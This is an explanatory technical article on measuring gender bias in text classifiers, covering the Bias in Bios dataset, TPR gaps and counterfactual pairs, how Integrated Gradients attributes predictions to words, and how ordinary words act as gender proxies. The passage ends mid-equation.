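# Integrated Gradients for finding words that stand in for gender in text classifiers, and debiasing by removing them

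## Text classifiers, gender bias and how it is measured

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text to a category, such as spam or not spam, toxic or harmless, nurse or surgeon. Developers usually build one by collecting many examples labelled by people, then running a training procedure that adjusts the program's internal numbers until its outputs mostly match the labels. Those numbers can come to reflect any pattern in the examples, including differences in how men and women describe themselves. The classifier can therefore treat men and women differently even if it is never given anyone's gender. One proposed remedy is to find the words responsible with Integrated Gradients, a method that divides a single prediction into contributions from each input word, then delete those words and retrain the classifier.

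A well-known case is a recruiting tool that Amazon built and abandoned. The Reuters report *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) draws on interviews with five people familiar with the project. From 2014, an Amazon team built programs that rated job applicants from one to five stars. The programs learned from résumés sent to the company over ten years, most of them from men. By 2015, Amazon had realised that the ratings for software developers and other technical posts were not gender-neutral. The programs gave lower ratings to résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and to graduates of two women's colleges.

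Engineers edited the programs to make them neutral to these particular terms, but Dastin's sources said this did not guarantee that the programs wouldn't sort candidates in other discriminatory ways. The team had made 500 models, each of which handled some 50,000 terms from past résumés. Neutralising one term does not remove the pattern in the old résumés that made it useful, and thousands of other terms may follow the same pattern. According to one source, the technology favoured candidates who used verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured", which few people would think to include in a list of gendered words.

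Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017. Besides being biased, the programs recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs. Amazon said that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

### Inside a text classifier

Software first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then replaces each token with an embedding, a list of numbers (often a hundred or more) that represents it. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar lists. Developers often take their embeddings from a model already trained on a very large body of text. The classifier then starts with useful information about words, but it may also inherit unintended biases from that text, as Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi (2019) point out in *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification*. The rest of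 the model uses the embeddings to calculate a score for each category.

A gradient is a list of numbers giving how fast the result of such a calculation changes as each number that goes into it changes slightly. Training repeatedly uses the gradient of the error to adjust each internal number in the direction that shrinks the error. The gradient of a score with respect to the embeddings gives information about individual words. Fine-tuning means taking a model that has already had general training on a large body of text, such as Google's BERT, and training it further on a smaller labelled set for one task.

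### The Bias in Bios dataset

Because companies seldom publish the résumés they receive, much of the research uses public biographies instead. De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Bias in Bios*, collected 397,340 short English biographies from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. Each biography contained a phrase naming the person's occupation, such as "is a registered nurse". The researchers removed the sentence with that phrase, kept the occupation as the label, and trained classifiers to predict the label from the remaining text. The dataset covers 28 occupations, from professor (118,400 biographies) down to rapper (1,406), and the median biography is 72 tokens long.

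They trained three kinds of classifier. One records only which words occur in the biography (a bag of words), another averages the embeddings of those words, and the third is a neural network that processes the words in order. Each kind had one version for the full text and one for scrubbed text. Scrubbing removes explicit gender markers, which here were the person's first name and the words "he", "she", "her", "his", "him", "hers", "himself", "herself", "mr", "mrs" and "ms". Words like "husband" and "mother" stayed in.

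The researchers behind Bias in Bios labelled each person male or female based on the pronouns in their biography. A finding about "women" in this dataset is therefore, strictly, about people whose biographies say "she". The researchers reasoned that people usually write such biographies themselves, or someone who knows them does, so the pronoun is probably the person's own choice. They also acknowledged that using only two labels erases people who fit neither. Most datasets in this field use the same two labels, usually inferred from pronouns. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) still codes gender as binary because the US employment statistics it uses for comparison do.

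### The true positive rate gap

For a given occupation and gender, the true positive rate (TPR) is the share of people of that gender in that occupation whom the classifier labels correctly. The TPR gap is the difference between women and men:

$$\mathrm{TPR}_{g,y} = P(\hat{Y} = y \mid G = g,\ Y = y)$$

$$\mathrm{Gap}_{\mathrm{female},y} = \mathrm{TPR}_{\mathrm{female},y} - \mathrm{TPR}_{\mathrm{male},y}$$

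Here *Y* is the person's true occupation, *Ŷ* the predicted one and *G* the person's gender.

In the test data of De-Arteaga and colleagues, 146 of every 1,000 surgeons are women and 854 are men. The bag-of-words classifier, with gender markers left in, recognised 54.5% of the women (about 80) and 71% of the men (about 606). The gap is 0.545 − 0.71 = −0.165, or 16.5 percentage points against women. If a recruiter contacted only the surgeons the classifier recognised, 11.6% of them would be women, compared with 14.6% of all surgeons.

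The same pattern held beyond surgery. The larger the share of women in an occupation, the more the gap favoured women, with a correlation between 0.82 and 0.86 for the three kinds of classifier. The classifiers therefore tended to be worse at recognising people of whichever gender was already scarce in an occupation. Scrubbing made the gaps smaller and barely reduced accuracy, but some gaps remained very large, and the correlation fell only to between 0.71 and 0.74.

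With 28 occupations there are 28 gaps, and researchers summarise them in different ways. Prost and colleagues average their absolute values. Others take the root mean square (square each gap, average the squares, take the root), which gives more weight to the occupations with the largest gaps. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) uses the average of the squares without taking the root. The choice can change the result a great deal. For one Llama 3.1 model on these biographies, *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) reports an overall TPR difference between men and women of 6.05 points and a root mean square across occupations of 28.50, probably because gaps in favour of men and gaps in favour of women partly cancel in the first figure but not in the second. Figures from different papers are comparable only if the papers used the same summary.

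A small gap also means little unless accuracy is reported with it. *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026) tested 16 open language models on 30,000 of the biographies, using a related measure, the distance between the distributions of occupations predicted for men and for women. SmolLM2-1.7B had a gap of 13.3%, compared with 28.3% for Qwen2.5-0.5B, but it named the right occupation only 28.7% of the time, compared with 47.1% for Qwen2.5-0.5B.

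### Counterfactual pairs

The TPR gap compares different people, who may differ in much besides gender. A counterfactual pair instead consists of two texts that are identical except for their explicit gender terms, which are swapped. If *x* is the original, *x′* the swapped version and *f* the classifier's output, the measure is the size of the change, |*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x′*)|, averaged over many pairs. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, set out this measure for identity terms in general. Their example was a toxicity classifier that gave "Some people are gay" a 98% chance of being toxic and "Some people are straight" 2%. They also warned that some pairs should not get equal outputs, since swapping a word can turn an insult into a harmless remark.

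De-Arteaga and colleagues ran a version of this test by removing first names and swapping the other markers. The predicted occupation changed for 5.5% of biographies with the bag-of-words classifier, 12.2% with averaged embeddings and 4.6% with the neural network. They noted that the test shows what the classifier would predict if the same biography used the other gender's markers, but not what it would predict if the person were of the other gender, because that person might have written a different biography.

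Recent audits of language models in hiring use the same design, usually with names as the gender signal, and often find bias in the opposite direction to Amazon's. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave each of 13 models 48,048 pairs of candidate profiles and asked whether to invite the candidate to a phone screen. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, favoured men by 1.92 percentage points. Ten of the twelve later models favoured women, by 0.18 to 5.80 points, and two showed no significant gap. The measured bias also depends on the question put to the model. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), models were up to three times as likely to hire the woman when two candidates were otherwise identical, but recommended paying her less.

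### Gender leakage

Gender leakage is how well a newly trained classifier can predict gender from the text or from the model's internal representation of it. The definition follows *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018), in which an attribute counts as leaked if such a classifier beats chance, which is 50% on data with equal numbers of men and women.

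The definition specifies a newly trained classifier because a model can be trained to make one gender classifier fail while its representations still contain information about gender. Elazar and Goldberg trained a model to predict whether a tweet mentioned another user, and also trained it to make an attached gender classifier fail. By the end, that classifier was right only about half the time, no better than guessing. But a new classifier, trained afterwards on the same representations, still got the author's gender right 58.5% of the time, barely below the 60.1% they measured when they made no attempt at removal. Even with a new classifier, a low leakage figure is only a lower bound, since a stronger classifier might recover more.

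De-Arteaga and colleagues tested how well classifiers could predict gender from scrubbed biographies, using a sample with equal numbers of men and women in each of 21 occupations. A bag-of-words classifier was right 65.5% of the time, and a neural network was right 68.2% of the time. So many words correlated with gender to some degree that the researchers judged it infeasible to delete them all.

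### When the measures disagree

Scrubbing affects the three measures differently. Removing the pronouns and titles makes the two texts of a counterfactual pair identical, so any classifier must give them the same output, and the counterfactual measure drops to zero by construction. But ordinary words still stand in for gender, so a new classifier can still guess gender about two times in three, and the TPR gaps still follow the gender balance of the occupations.

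Chen, Ji and Evans (2024), in *Addressing Both Statistical and Causal Gender Fairness in NLP Models*, showed the same thing without deleting any text. They trained a bag-of-words classifier on the biographies and set its weights for explicit gender words to zero. The average change on counterfactual pairs fell to zero for every occupation, but most occupations kept a TPR gap. Fine-tuning BERT on the biographies together with gender-swapped copies brought the counterfactual measure close to zero for all occupations but did not significantly reduce the TPR gap. Balancing the training data between men and women, by dropping or reweighting examples, reduced both measures, and combining balancing with swapped copies worked best. For a few occupations, such as DJ and pastor, the original model favoured men by one measure and women by the other.

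Sometimes an improvement on pairs comes with a worse result for groups. In *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, Jung, Yu and colleagues (2026) made pairs of face photographs by editing features such as beards and jawlines. Training a hair-colour classifier to give both pictures in a pair the same answer cut the share of changed predictions from 10.26% to 2.53%. But the largest difference in prediction rates between men and women with the same true hair colour rose from 47.10 to 51.01 points. They attribute this to the edits leaving hair length unchanged, so the classifier could still rely on it. Hair length plays much the same part in these photographs as "executed" did in the résumés.

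Conversely, Garg and colleagues note that a classifier can be equally accurate for two groups on real texts and still go wrong on swapped versions of those texts, if the groups appear in quite different contexts.

Lower leakage does not reliably come with a smaller TPR gap. Prost and colleagues found that versions of their classifier with less recoverable gender information also had smaller gaps. *Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?* (Shen, Han and colleagues, 2022) compared a wider range of methods on the same dataset and found no such pattern.

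| Study | Version of the classifier | TPR gap (points) | Gender leakage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prost and colleagues | Full text | 9.1 | 86 |
| Prost and colleagues | Scrubbed text | 7.0 | 68 |
| Shen and colleagues | No debiasing | 14.9 | 98.0 |
| Shen and colleagues | Trained to mix men and women in its representations | 15.7 | 76.3 |
| Shen and colleagues | Given gender openly, with balanced training | 9.6 | 100 |

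The gaps in the table can be compared only within each study, because the first study averages absolute gaps and the second takes their root mean square. In the second study, the method that cut leakage most left the gap slightly larger, and the model that received gender as an input had a gap about a third smaller than the untreated model. This can happen because leakage measures how much gender information someone could recover from a representation, while the TPR gap depends on how the classifier uses that representation. A model that has gender available can use it to correct for a skew in the training data. Shen and colleagues also found a correlation of −0.222 between low leakage and small gaps on the biographies. That figure rests on five groups of methods with a handful of runs each, so it is better evidence that no dependable link exists than that the link is negative.

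## How Integrated Gradients divides a prediction among tokens

An attribution is a number for how much one token contributed to one prediction. If a classifier labels a biography "nurse", a developer may want to know how much "nursing", "she" and each of the other words contributed to that label. In a linear model, where every input has a fixed weight, developers routinely multiply each weight by the value of its input to see what produced an output. In a neural network, the gradient is used in place of the weights, but it describes the model's behavior only very close to the actual input, where the output may have stopped changing.

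### The saturation problem

Suppose that a classifier's score for "nurse" depends on two words:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \min(1,\ x_1 + x_2)$$

Here *x*₁ is 1 if the biography contains "she" and 0 if it doesn't, and *x*₂ is the same for "nursing". Either word alone raises the score from 0 to 1, and having both raises it no further because the score cannot go above 1. In a biography with both words, the sum is 2, so a slight change in either input leaves the score at 1. The gradient is therefore zero for both words, even though the prediction depends on them.

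Deleting one word at a time doesn't help either, because the score stays at 1 as long as "she" or "nursing" remains. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, used a small network with this behaviour to show that both approaches fail when an output is saturated, meaning it has levelled off. Classifiers that output probabilities are prone to this, because a probability close to 1 can barely rise further.

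Integrated Gradients (IG) instead collects gradients along the whole route from a baseline to the input. The baseline is a reference input that stands for "no information", which in this example is a biography with neither word, (0, 0). Moving in a straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) raises both inputs together:

| Share of the way from baseline to input | Score | Gradient for "she" | Gradient for "nursing" |
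|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.4 | 1 | 1 |
| 40% | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| 60% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 100% | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Each gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second half, so its average is 0.5. IG multiplies that average by the change in the input, which is 1 for both words, so each word gets an attribution of 0.5. The two attributions add up to 1, which is the difference between the biography's score and the baseline's score.

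An attribution of 0.5 is a share of that difference. It doesn't measure how much the score would change if someone deleted the word. If a developer removed "she" from this biography because of its attribution, the score would not change.

Other common attribution methods compute their scores differently. Occlusion removes or masks one word at a time and records how much the output changes, so it gives both words in the example a score of zero. SHAP estimates each word's Shapley value, which is the word's average contribution over all possible orders of adding the words to the baseline. In the example, "she" contributes 1 if it is added first and 0 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is 0.5, the same as its IG score. LIME runs the model on many copies of the text with random words missing, fits a linear model to the results, and uses that model's weights as the scores.

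### The formula and its axioms

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced IG. For a model *f*, an input *x* and a baseline *b*, the attribution to input number *i* is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(b + \alpha(x - b)\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The variable *α* runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The integral is the average gradient along the line, and the factor in front is the change in that input from its baseline value.

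They derived this formula from axioms, properties that any attribution method ought to have, because testing methods by experiment had frustrated them. If someone alters the most highly rated parts of an input and the output drops, the drop may occur only because the altered input is unlike anything in the model's training data. An odd attribution could also come from a fault in either the method or the model. In one of their own tests, a model that sorted questions by type treated the name "Charles" as a sign of a yes/no question. They took this to be an undesirable correlation that the model had learned, though it looks like a mistake in the attribution.

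Sensitivity has two parts. If the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and the model's outputs for them differ, that feature must get a non-zero attribution. If the output does not depend on a feature, that feature must get zero. The plain gradient violates the first part, as Sundararajan and colleagues showed with min(1, *x*), which is essentially a one-word version of the "nurse" score. Going from *x* = 0 to *x* = 2 raises the output from 0 to 1, but the gradient at *x* = 2 is zero.

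Implementation invariance means that two models which always give the same outputs must get the same attributions, even if they compute those outputs differently. IG has this property because it uses only gradients, which depend on the function a network computes and not on how the network is wired. DeepLIFT, proposed by Shrikumar and colleagues, lacks this property. It handles saturation by replacing gradients with finite differences from a reference and passing these back through the network layer by layer. Finite differences do not generally obey the chain rule, so the result can depend on the network's intermediate steps. Sundararajan and colleagues built two networks with identical outputs to which DeepLIFT gave different attributions.

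Completeness is the property that attributions add up to the model's output on the input minus its output on the baseline:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = f(x) - f(b)$$

The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives a short proof that the IG scores add up to *f*(*x*) − *f*(*b*). Let *g*(*α*) be the model's output at a fraction *α* of the way along the line from *b* to *x*. By the chain rule, the slope of *g* is the sum of all the gradients, each multiplied by its *x*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ. Integrating the slope from 0 to 1 gives *g*(1) − *g*(0), which is *f*(*x*) − *f*(*b*). Integrating the sum term by term gives the IG scores.

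*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) points out that completeness gives meaning to the size and sign of an attribution. A plain gradient can show that one word matters more than another at a given point, but an IG score of 0.2 for "she" means that IG attributes 0.2 of the total change in the output to that word.

The completeness proof works for any smooth path between the baseline and the input. The total attribution therefore depends only on the two endpoints, but its division among words depends on the path, which the axioms do not determine. In the "nurse" example, a path that first raises "she" to 1 and then raises "nursing" would give "she" all the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues justify the straight line by symmetry. If two inputs are interchangeable in the model and have the same values, they should get the same attribution,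 and the straight line is the only single path that always ensures this.

Shapley values, which average over many paths, also treat interchangeable inputs alike, but they can disagree with IG. For the function min(*x*₁, *x*₂) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), IG gives all the credit to *x*₁ because it is the smaller input all along the straight line from the baseline to the input. Shapley values give each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that the choice between these answers is somewhat subjective. Attribution methods often disagree in practice. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

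### Computing the scores for a text

A text model works on embeddings, so IG first produces a score for every entry of every token's embedding. A developer can turn these into one score per word in eight steps.

1. **Choose the output to explain.** A classifier for 28 occupations has 28 scores, and IG explains one at a time. This is usually the score of the predicted occupation. But to find out why a classifier failed to recognise a woman as a surgeon, it makes more sense to explain the score for "surgeon", even though the classifier predicted something else.
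2. **Choose a baseline** with as many tokens as the text. Models like BERT add special tokens at the start and end of each text, and developers normally leave these unchanged in the baseline.
3. **Interpolate.** For *k* = 1, 2, …, *m*, calculate the embeddings *k*/*m* of the way from the baseline to the text. All the tokens move together.
4. **Average the gradients.** Run the model on each of the *m* interpolated inputs, compute the gradient of the chosen output, and take the average.
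5. **Multiply** each entry of the averaged gradient by the difference between the text's embedding and the baseline's embedding in that entry.
6. **Add up the entries** of each token to get one score per token.
7. **Merge word pieces** by adding their scores.
8. **Check completeness.** Compare the sum of all scores with *f*(*x*) − *f*(*b*).

Steps 3 to 6 fit into one formula, which Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) give in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*. If *x*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ now stand for the whole embeddings of token *i*, its score is

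$$s_i = \left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_{x_i} f\Big(b + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - b)\Big)\right)\cdot (x_i - b_i)$$

where the dot stands for multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the products.

Many models split less common words into pieces, so the pieces' scores need to be merged. In *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025) found that a RoBERTa model (a close relative of BERT) split "unmotivated" into three tokens. Adding the three scores keeps the total intact, while averaging them or taking the largest would break completeness. The researchers found that in phrases like "not lazy", "not" often received most of the credit, so they also added up scores over grammatical groups of words. The score of a word like "not" depends on the words around it, which matters when choosing single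 words to remove.

The completeness check shows whether *m* is large enough. With the five steps in the table above, each word gets 0.4, so the scores add up to 0.8 instead of 1, an error of 20%. With 101 steps, each word gets 0.495 and the error is 1%. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend adding steps if the totals don't roughly match, and found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the error within 5%.

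The check can also catch programming mistakes. A notebook by Potts (2022) for a Stanford course includes a toy version of IG that calculates the interpolated points as (*b* + *k*/*m*)(*x* − *b*). This is correct only when the baseline is zero, as it is in the notebook's example. With any other baseline, the points would lie off the line and the totals would usually fail to match. For its real examples, the notebook uses Captum, a widely used software library that includes IG.

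In one of those examples, a simple classifier labelled the sentence "No one goes unindicted here, which is probably for the best" as positive, although the correct label was neutral. The classifier reacted almost entirely to the word "best", which got an attribution of 0.43 towards "positive". The next highest was the comma, with 0.045, and "goes" got −0.039, so it counted slightly against the label.

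### Choosing a baseline

IG scores each token by comparing the input with a baseline, and text has no obvious blank input to use as one. Sundararajan and colleagues set all the embeddings to zero. They acknowledged that this is not a valid text, but argued that training tends to give unimportant words short embeddings, so a zero embedding is the limiting case of an unimportant word. Another common choice is the padding token, which software uses to fill up short texts to a standard length. A third is the mask token, which replaces the words that a model like BERT learns to guess during training. Some researchers use the average of all the embeddings in the vocabulary.

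Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, argues for using the mask token as the baseline. A model never learns a meaning for padding, so the padding embedding could be close to some words and far from others. IG multiplies gradients by the distance from the baseline, so a word close to the baseline may get too little credit. During training, the mask token replaces many different words, which ideally leaves it about equally close to all of them. Enguehard found that switching from padding to the mask token greatly improved IG's results on movie reviews. Bastings and colleagues also got mostly better results for BERT with the mask token than with a zero or padding baseline.

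Aghababaei and colleagues found the opposite. They compared four baselines on a RoBERTa model that scores how strongly a text expresses agency, meaning the pursuit of goals. The mask token did worst on all four datasets, by a small but statistically significant margin. The zero, padding and average-embedding baselines did about equally well, and the researchers chose the zero baseline because it gave the model output closest to zero.

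It isn't clear why the studies disagree. They used different models and tasks, and a model can lose some of its familiarity with the mask token during fine-tuning, when mask tokens no longer appear. Bastings and colleagues got clearly different results for BERT with zero and padding references, although Ballestero Ribó (2025) states in *Explaining Word Interactions Using Integrated Directional Gradients* that BERT's padding embedding is zero. It is therefore safer to test both. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest computing scores against several references in some cases, which seems sensible for anyone who plans to delete words based on the result.

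The choice of baseline also depends on the kind of model. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses the mask token as the baseline for a language model that was trained to fill in masked tokens at every position, and so learned to treat the mask as an absence of information. Models that generate text one token after another, as most chatbots do, have no such token, and they aren't trained to treat zero embeddings or padding that way either.

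Sundararajan and colleagues also recommend a baseline whose output is close to zero, because the attributions then divide up the output itself. This may be hard with occupation classifiers. Professors make up 30% of the biographies in Bias in Bios, so a classifier trained on them might well give a blank text a substantial probability of "professor". The attributions would then divide up only the rise from that level. For a classifier that predicts gender, a neutral baseline should give a probability of about 50%.

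A baseline can also be a real text, such as the gender-swapped version from a counterfactual pair. The attributions then add up exactly to the difference between the outputs for the two texts. But any token that is the same in both texts has an embedding difference of zero, so its attribution is also zero. Only the swapped words, such as "she" and "her", can get any attribution. Finding words like "nursing" that may stand in for gender therefore requires a baseline that doesn't contain them.

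Averaging over many baselines makes the attributions depend less on any single one. Expected Gradients, which Sarpong and Commey describe, draws baselines at random from the training data. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) draws them from points along the straight line between *b* and *x*. Its attributions no longer add up to *f*(*x*) − *f*(*b*), but to the difference between *f*(*x*) and the average output along the line. In the "nurse" example, with baselines spread evenly along the line, that average is 0.75, so "she" and "nursing" would get 0.125 each instead of 0.5.

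### Probabilities, signs and steps

A classifier first calculates a raw score for each category, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. IG can explain either. Bastings and colleagues compared the two using classifiers they had trained to rely on artificial words, so they knew which tokens mattered. Switching from logits to probabilities changed the results for IG but made little difference to other gradient methods.

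With two categories, converting the logit to a probability *p* multiplies the gradient by *p*(1 − *p*). At a single point, this factor is the same for every token, so the ranking of the tokens stays the same. But IG adds up gradients from many points, each with its own factor, and the factor is close to zero wherever the classifier is nearly certain. Attributions for a probability therefore come mostly from the part of the line where the classifier is undecided, while attributions for a logit give every part equal weight. With more than two categories, a word can also raise the probability of "nurse" just by lowering the logit for "physician". For BERT, Bastings and colleagues generally got better results with logits.

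The method of combining the entries of a token's embedding also changes the scores. A signed sum, as in step 6, preserves completeness and shows whether a token raises or lowers the classifier's score. The main alternative is the L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If a token has two entries of +0.3 and −0.3, the signed sum is 0 but the L2 norm is 0.42. The norm is never negative, so it cannot distinguish a word that counts towards "surgeon" from one that counts against it. This is a serious drawback when investigating why a classifier overlooks women who are surgeons, because the words of interest are the ones that lower the score.

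The norm is useful for plain gradients, which have no completeness to preserve. Bastings and colleagues found that it worked far better on BERT than averaging the entries, which let positive and negative values cancel out.

Processing the scores further can also remove information. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026), a study of models that handle both text and images, computes signed sums but then reports each token's share of the total absolute score, which drops the signs. Potts subtracts the average score from every token's score before displaying the results, so a score of zero no longer means that the token contributed nothing. For a list of words to remove, it is best to store the raw signed scores.

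IG needs enough steps, but adding more beyond that makes little difference to which words it finds influential. With a single step from a zero baseline, IG multiplies the gradient at the actual text by the embedding (a method called gradient times input), which gives both words in the "nurse" example a score of zero. Enguehard found that going from 50 to 250 steps on a BERT model cut the error in completeness from 0.304 to 0.055 but barely changed how well IG identified influential words. Aghababaei and colleagues saw the same above 50 steps and chose 300 to keep the error low on short texts. Models that behave less regularly need more steps, and Sundararajan and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system.

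Every step requires another run of the model. At 300 steps, Aghababaei and colleagues needed 0.45 seconds per tweet. At that rate, scoring all the biographies in Bias in Bios would take about 50 hours, probably more because biographies are longer than tweets. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* uses only eight steps.

### Paths that pass between words

The points on a straight line from a black baseline image to a photograph are darker versions of the photograph, which still look like images. But token embeddings are separate points, and a point halfway between the padding token and a word such as "nursing" usually doesn't correspond to any word. The model has trained only on embeddings of real tokens, so its gradients at such a point may be a poor guide to how it handles language.

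Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, proposed a path that stays closer to real words. Their method starts at the actual word and searches its nearest neighbours in the vocabulary for the next point. Each entry of the embedding must move from the word's value towards the baseline's value without reversing, and a neighbour rarely satisfies this in every entry. The version that did best on average picks the neighbour that needs the least adjustment, shifts the entries that break this rule into the allowed range, and repeats the search from that neighbour until it has enough points. The method then adds up gradients along the path, multiplying each by the length of its step. Completeness still holds because the path has the same endpoints.

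The new path ran closer to real words. On one model, its average distance to the nearest word fell from 0.344 to 0.229. Sanyal and Ren tested three models on three sets of movie reviews and reported that the new path gave better explanations than IG and other gradient methods in eight of the nine combinations. But they used padding as the baseline. When Enguehard repeated the comparison with the mask token, ordinary IG beat the discretized version in all nine combinations on comprehensiveness, which measures how far the prediction drops without the highest-scoring words. The choice of baseline may therefore matter more than the distance from real words.

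Enguehard saw a different problem with the straight line. Because all the words move at once, the points along the way are whole sentences of half-formed words, whose combined meaning may have little to do with the original. Sequential IG moves one word at a time from the mask token to its actual embedding and keeps the rest of the text fixed. Completeness then holds for each word separately:

$$\sum_j \mathrm{SIG}_{ij}(x) = f(x) - f(x \text{ with word } i \text{ masked})$$

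where *j* runs over the entries of the word's embedding. The scores of different words no longer add up to anything in particular.

The right-hand side of this equation is the change in the output when a mask token replaces the word, which is what occlusion measures. A word's total score under Sequential IG is therefore its occlusion score, apart from a final rescaling and the error from using a limited number of steps. A developer could get the occlusion score by running the model once more with the word masked. Sequential IG also shares occlusion's weakness with saturated outputs. In the "nurse" example, "nursing" keeps the output at 1 while "she" moves, so "she" gets zero. "Nursing" also gets zero, because "she" keeps the output at 1 while "nursing" moves.

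Sequential IG had higher comprehensiveness than ordinary IG in seven of Enguehard's nine combinations, but methods score well on that measure by predicting the effect of removing words, which occlusion measures directly. Aghababaei and colleagues found that Sequential IG improved results only on very short texts and took about ten times as long to run. At their speed, processing the biographies in Bias in Bios would take around three weeks.

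Neither method guarantees that the model sees realistic inputs. *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (2026), which deals with genetic data, objects that even if a path snaps each element to a valid value, the combination may never have been observed. Similarly, a string of real words can still be nonsense.

For large language models, the evidence on straight paths is mixed. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) reports that IG performs poorly on them because the path passes through inputs unlike those they were trained on. In its test, which used a zero baseline and the L2 norm, most of the attribution fell on the first few tokens, regardless of what they were. *GrAInS* (2025) found IG more reliable than plain gradients or SmoothGrad, both for language models and for models that also process images. SmoothGrad averages gradients over slightly randomised copies of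 the input. The two findings can both be true, since IG may beat other gradient methods and still do badly with a poor baseline.

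## How ordinary words come to stand in for gender

Integrated Gradients can show that "nursing" contributed 0.5 to a prediction of "nurse", but not whether the word helped because it describes the job or because most nurses in the training data are women. Before choosing words to remove, a developer needs a way to identify proxies, which are words that stand in for gender.

### Association and influence

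*Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) defines a program as using a proxy when something it computes is strongly associated with a protected attribute and influences its output. In one of the paper's examples, a retailer advertises baby products to people who bought prenatal vitamins and scent-free lotion. The retailer is using a proxy for pregnancy, even if its records don't mention pregnancy. It would not be using one if it chose advertisements based on purchases unrelated to pregnancy, even though it could still work out from the same records who was pregnant.

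A proxy word is statistically associated with gender and also influences the task classifier, the model whose decisions are meant to be fair. Many words meet only one of these conditions. "Ballet" may be much more common on women's résumés, but it does no harm if the classifier gives it no weight. The classifier may give "Python" a lot of weight, but the word isn't a proxy if male and female applicants mention it equally often. Gender leakage concerns only a word's association with gender, not its influence on the classifier.

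Datta and colleagues measure influence by replacing a value with that of a randomly chosen person and recording how often the output changes. For association, they use

$$d(X, Z) = 1 - \frac{H(X \mid Z) + H(Z \mid X)}{H(X, Z)}$$

where *X* is the possible proxy, *Z* is the protected attribute and *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. *H*(*X* | *Z*) is the uncertainty that remains about *X* when *Z* is known. The result is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if each determines the other. The formula requires prediction in both directions because a person's entire purchase history can usually predict pregnancy, and almost every model that used such a history would otherwise count as using a proxy.

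Single words score very low on this measure. Suppose "ballet" occurs in 20 of 500 women's résumés and in none of 500 men's. Every résumé with the word belongs to a woman, but *d* is only about 0.02, because the other 480 women don't use it. A classifier can still combine hundreds of such weak signals into a strong one. Datta and colleagues allow for this by testing both the inputs themselves and intermediate results that draw on several inputs.

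### Proxies and legitimate explanations

A word can meet both conditions and still be a reasonable basis for a decision. Datta and colleagues leave people to judge when it is. They suggest, for instance, that a lender might avoid health information and its proxies but make an exception for income and expenses, which are directly relevant to whether someone can repay a loan.

Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017) express the distinction in causal terms in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*. They start with the University of California, Berkeley, which admitted a smaller share of female applicants than male applicants. Women had applied more often to the most competitive departments, and within departments their acceptance rate was slightly higher than men's. Gender influenced the choice of department, and that choice influenced admission. If we accept this influence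 as non-discriminatory, department is what Kilbertus and colleagues call a resolving variable. Gender also influences a proxy, such as a name, but a proxy should not affect the decision.

A proxy and a resolving variable look the same in a causal diagram, with one arrow from gender to the variable and another from the variable to the decision. The difference is whether people consider the variable's influence on the decision acceptable. Kilbertus and colleagues describe two default positions. A sceptic objects to every route from gender to the decision unless it passes through a resolving variable. The benevolent view allows every route unless it passes through a known proxy. Deleting a list of gendered words fits the benevolent view, since any word not on the list stays in.

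They also proved that statistics alone cannot show whether gender reaches a prediction only through resolving variables, even after someone has decided which variables are resolving. They constructed two causal models that produce the same data and the same best predictor. In one, gender affects the prediction only through the resolving variable, while in the other it also does so by another route. The TPR gap and every other measure based on genders, labels and predictions would be identical in both.

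Their analysis also explains why deleting a proxy may not remove its effect. Let *P* record whether an applicant attended a women's college, let *A* be gender, and let *X* summarise the rest of the résumé. In a simple linear version, with *N* standing for everything else that shapes the résumé,

$$X = \alpha A + \beta P + N, \qquad R = \lambda_P P + \lambda_X X$$

where *R* is the classifier's score. Substituting the first equation into the second gives

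$$R = (\lambda_P + \lambda_X \beta)\,P + \lambda_X(\alpha A + N)$$

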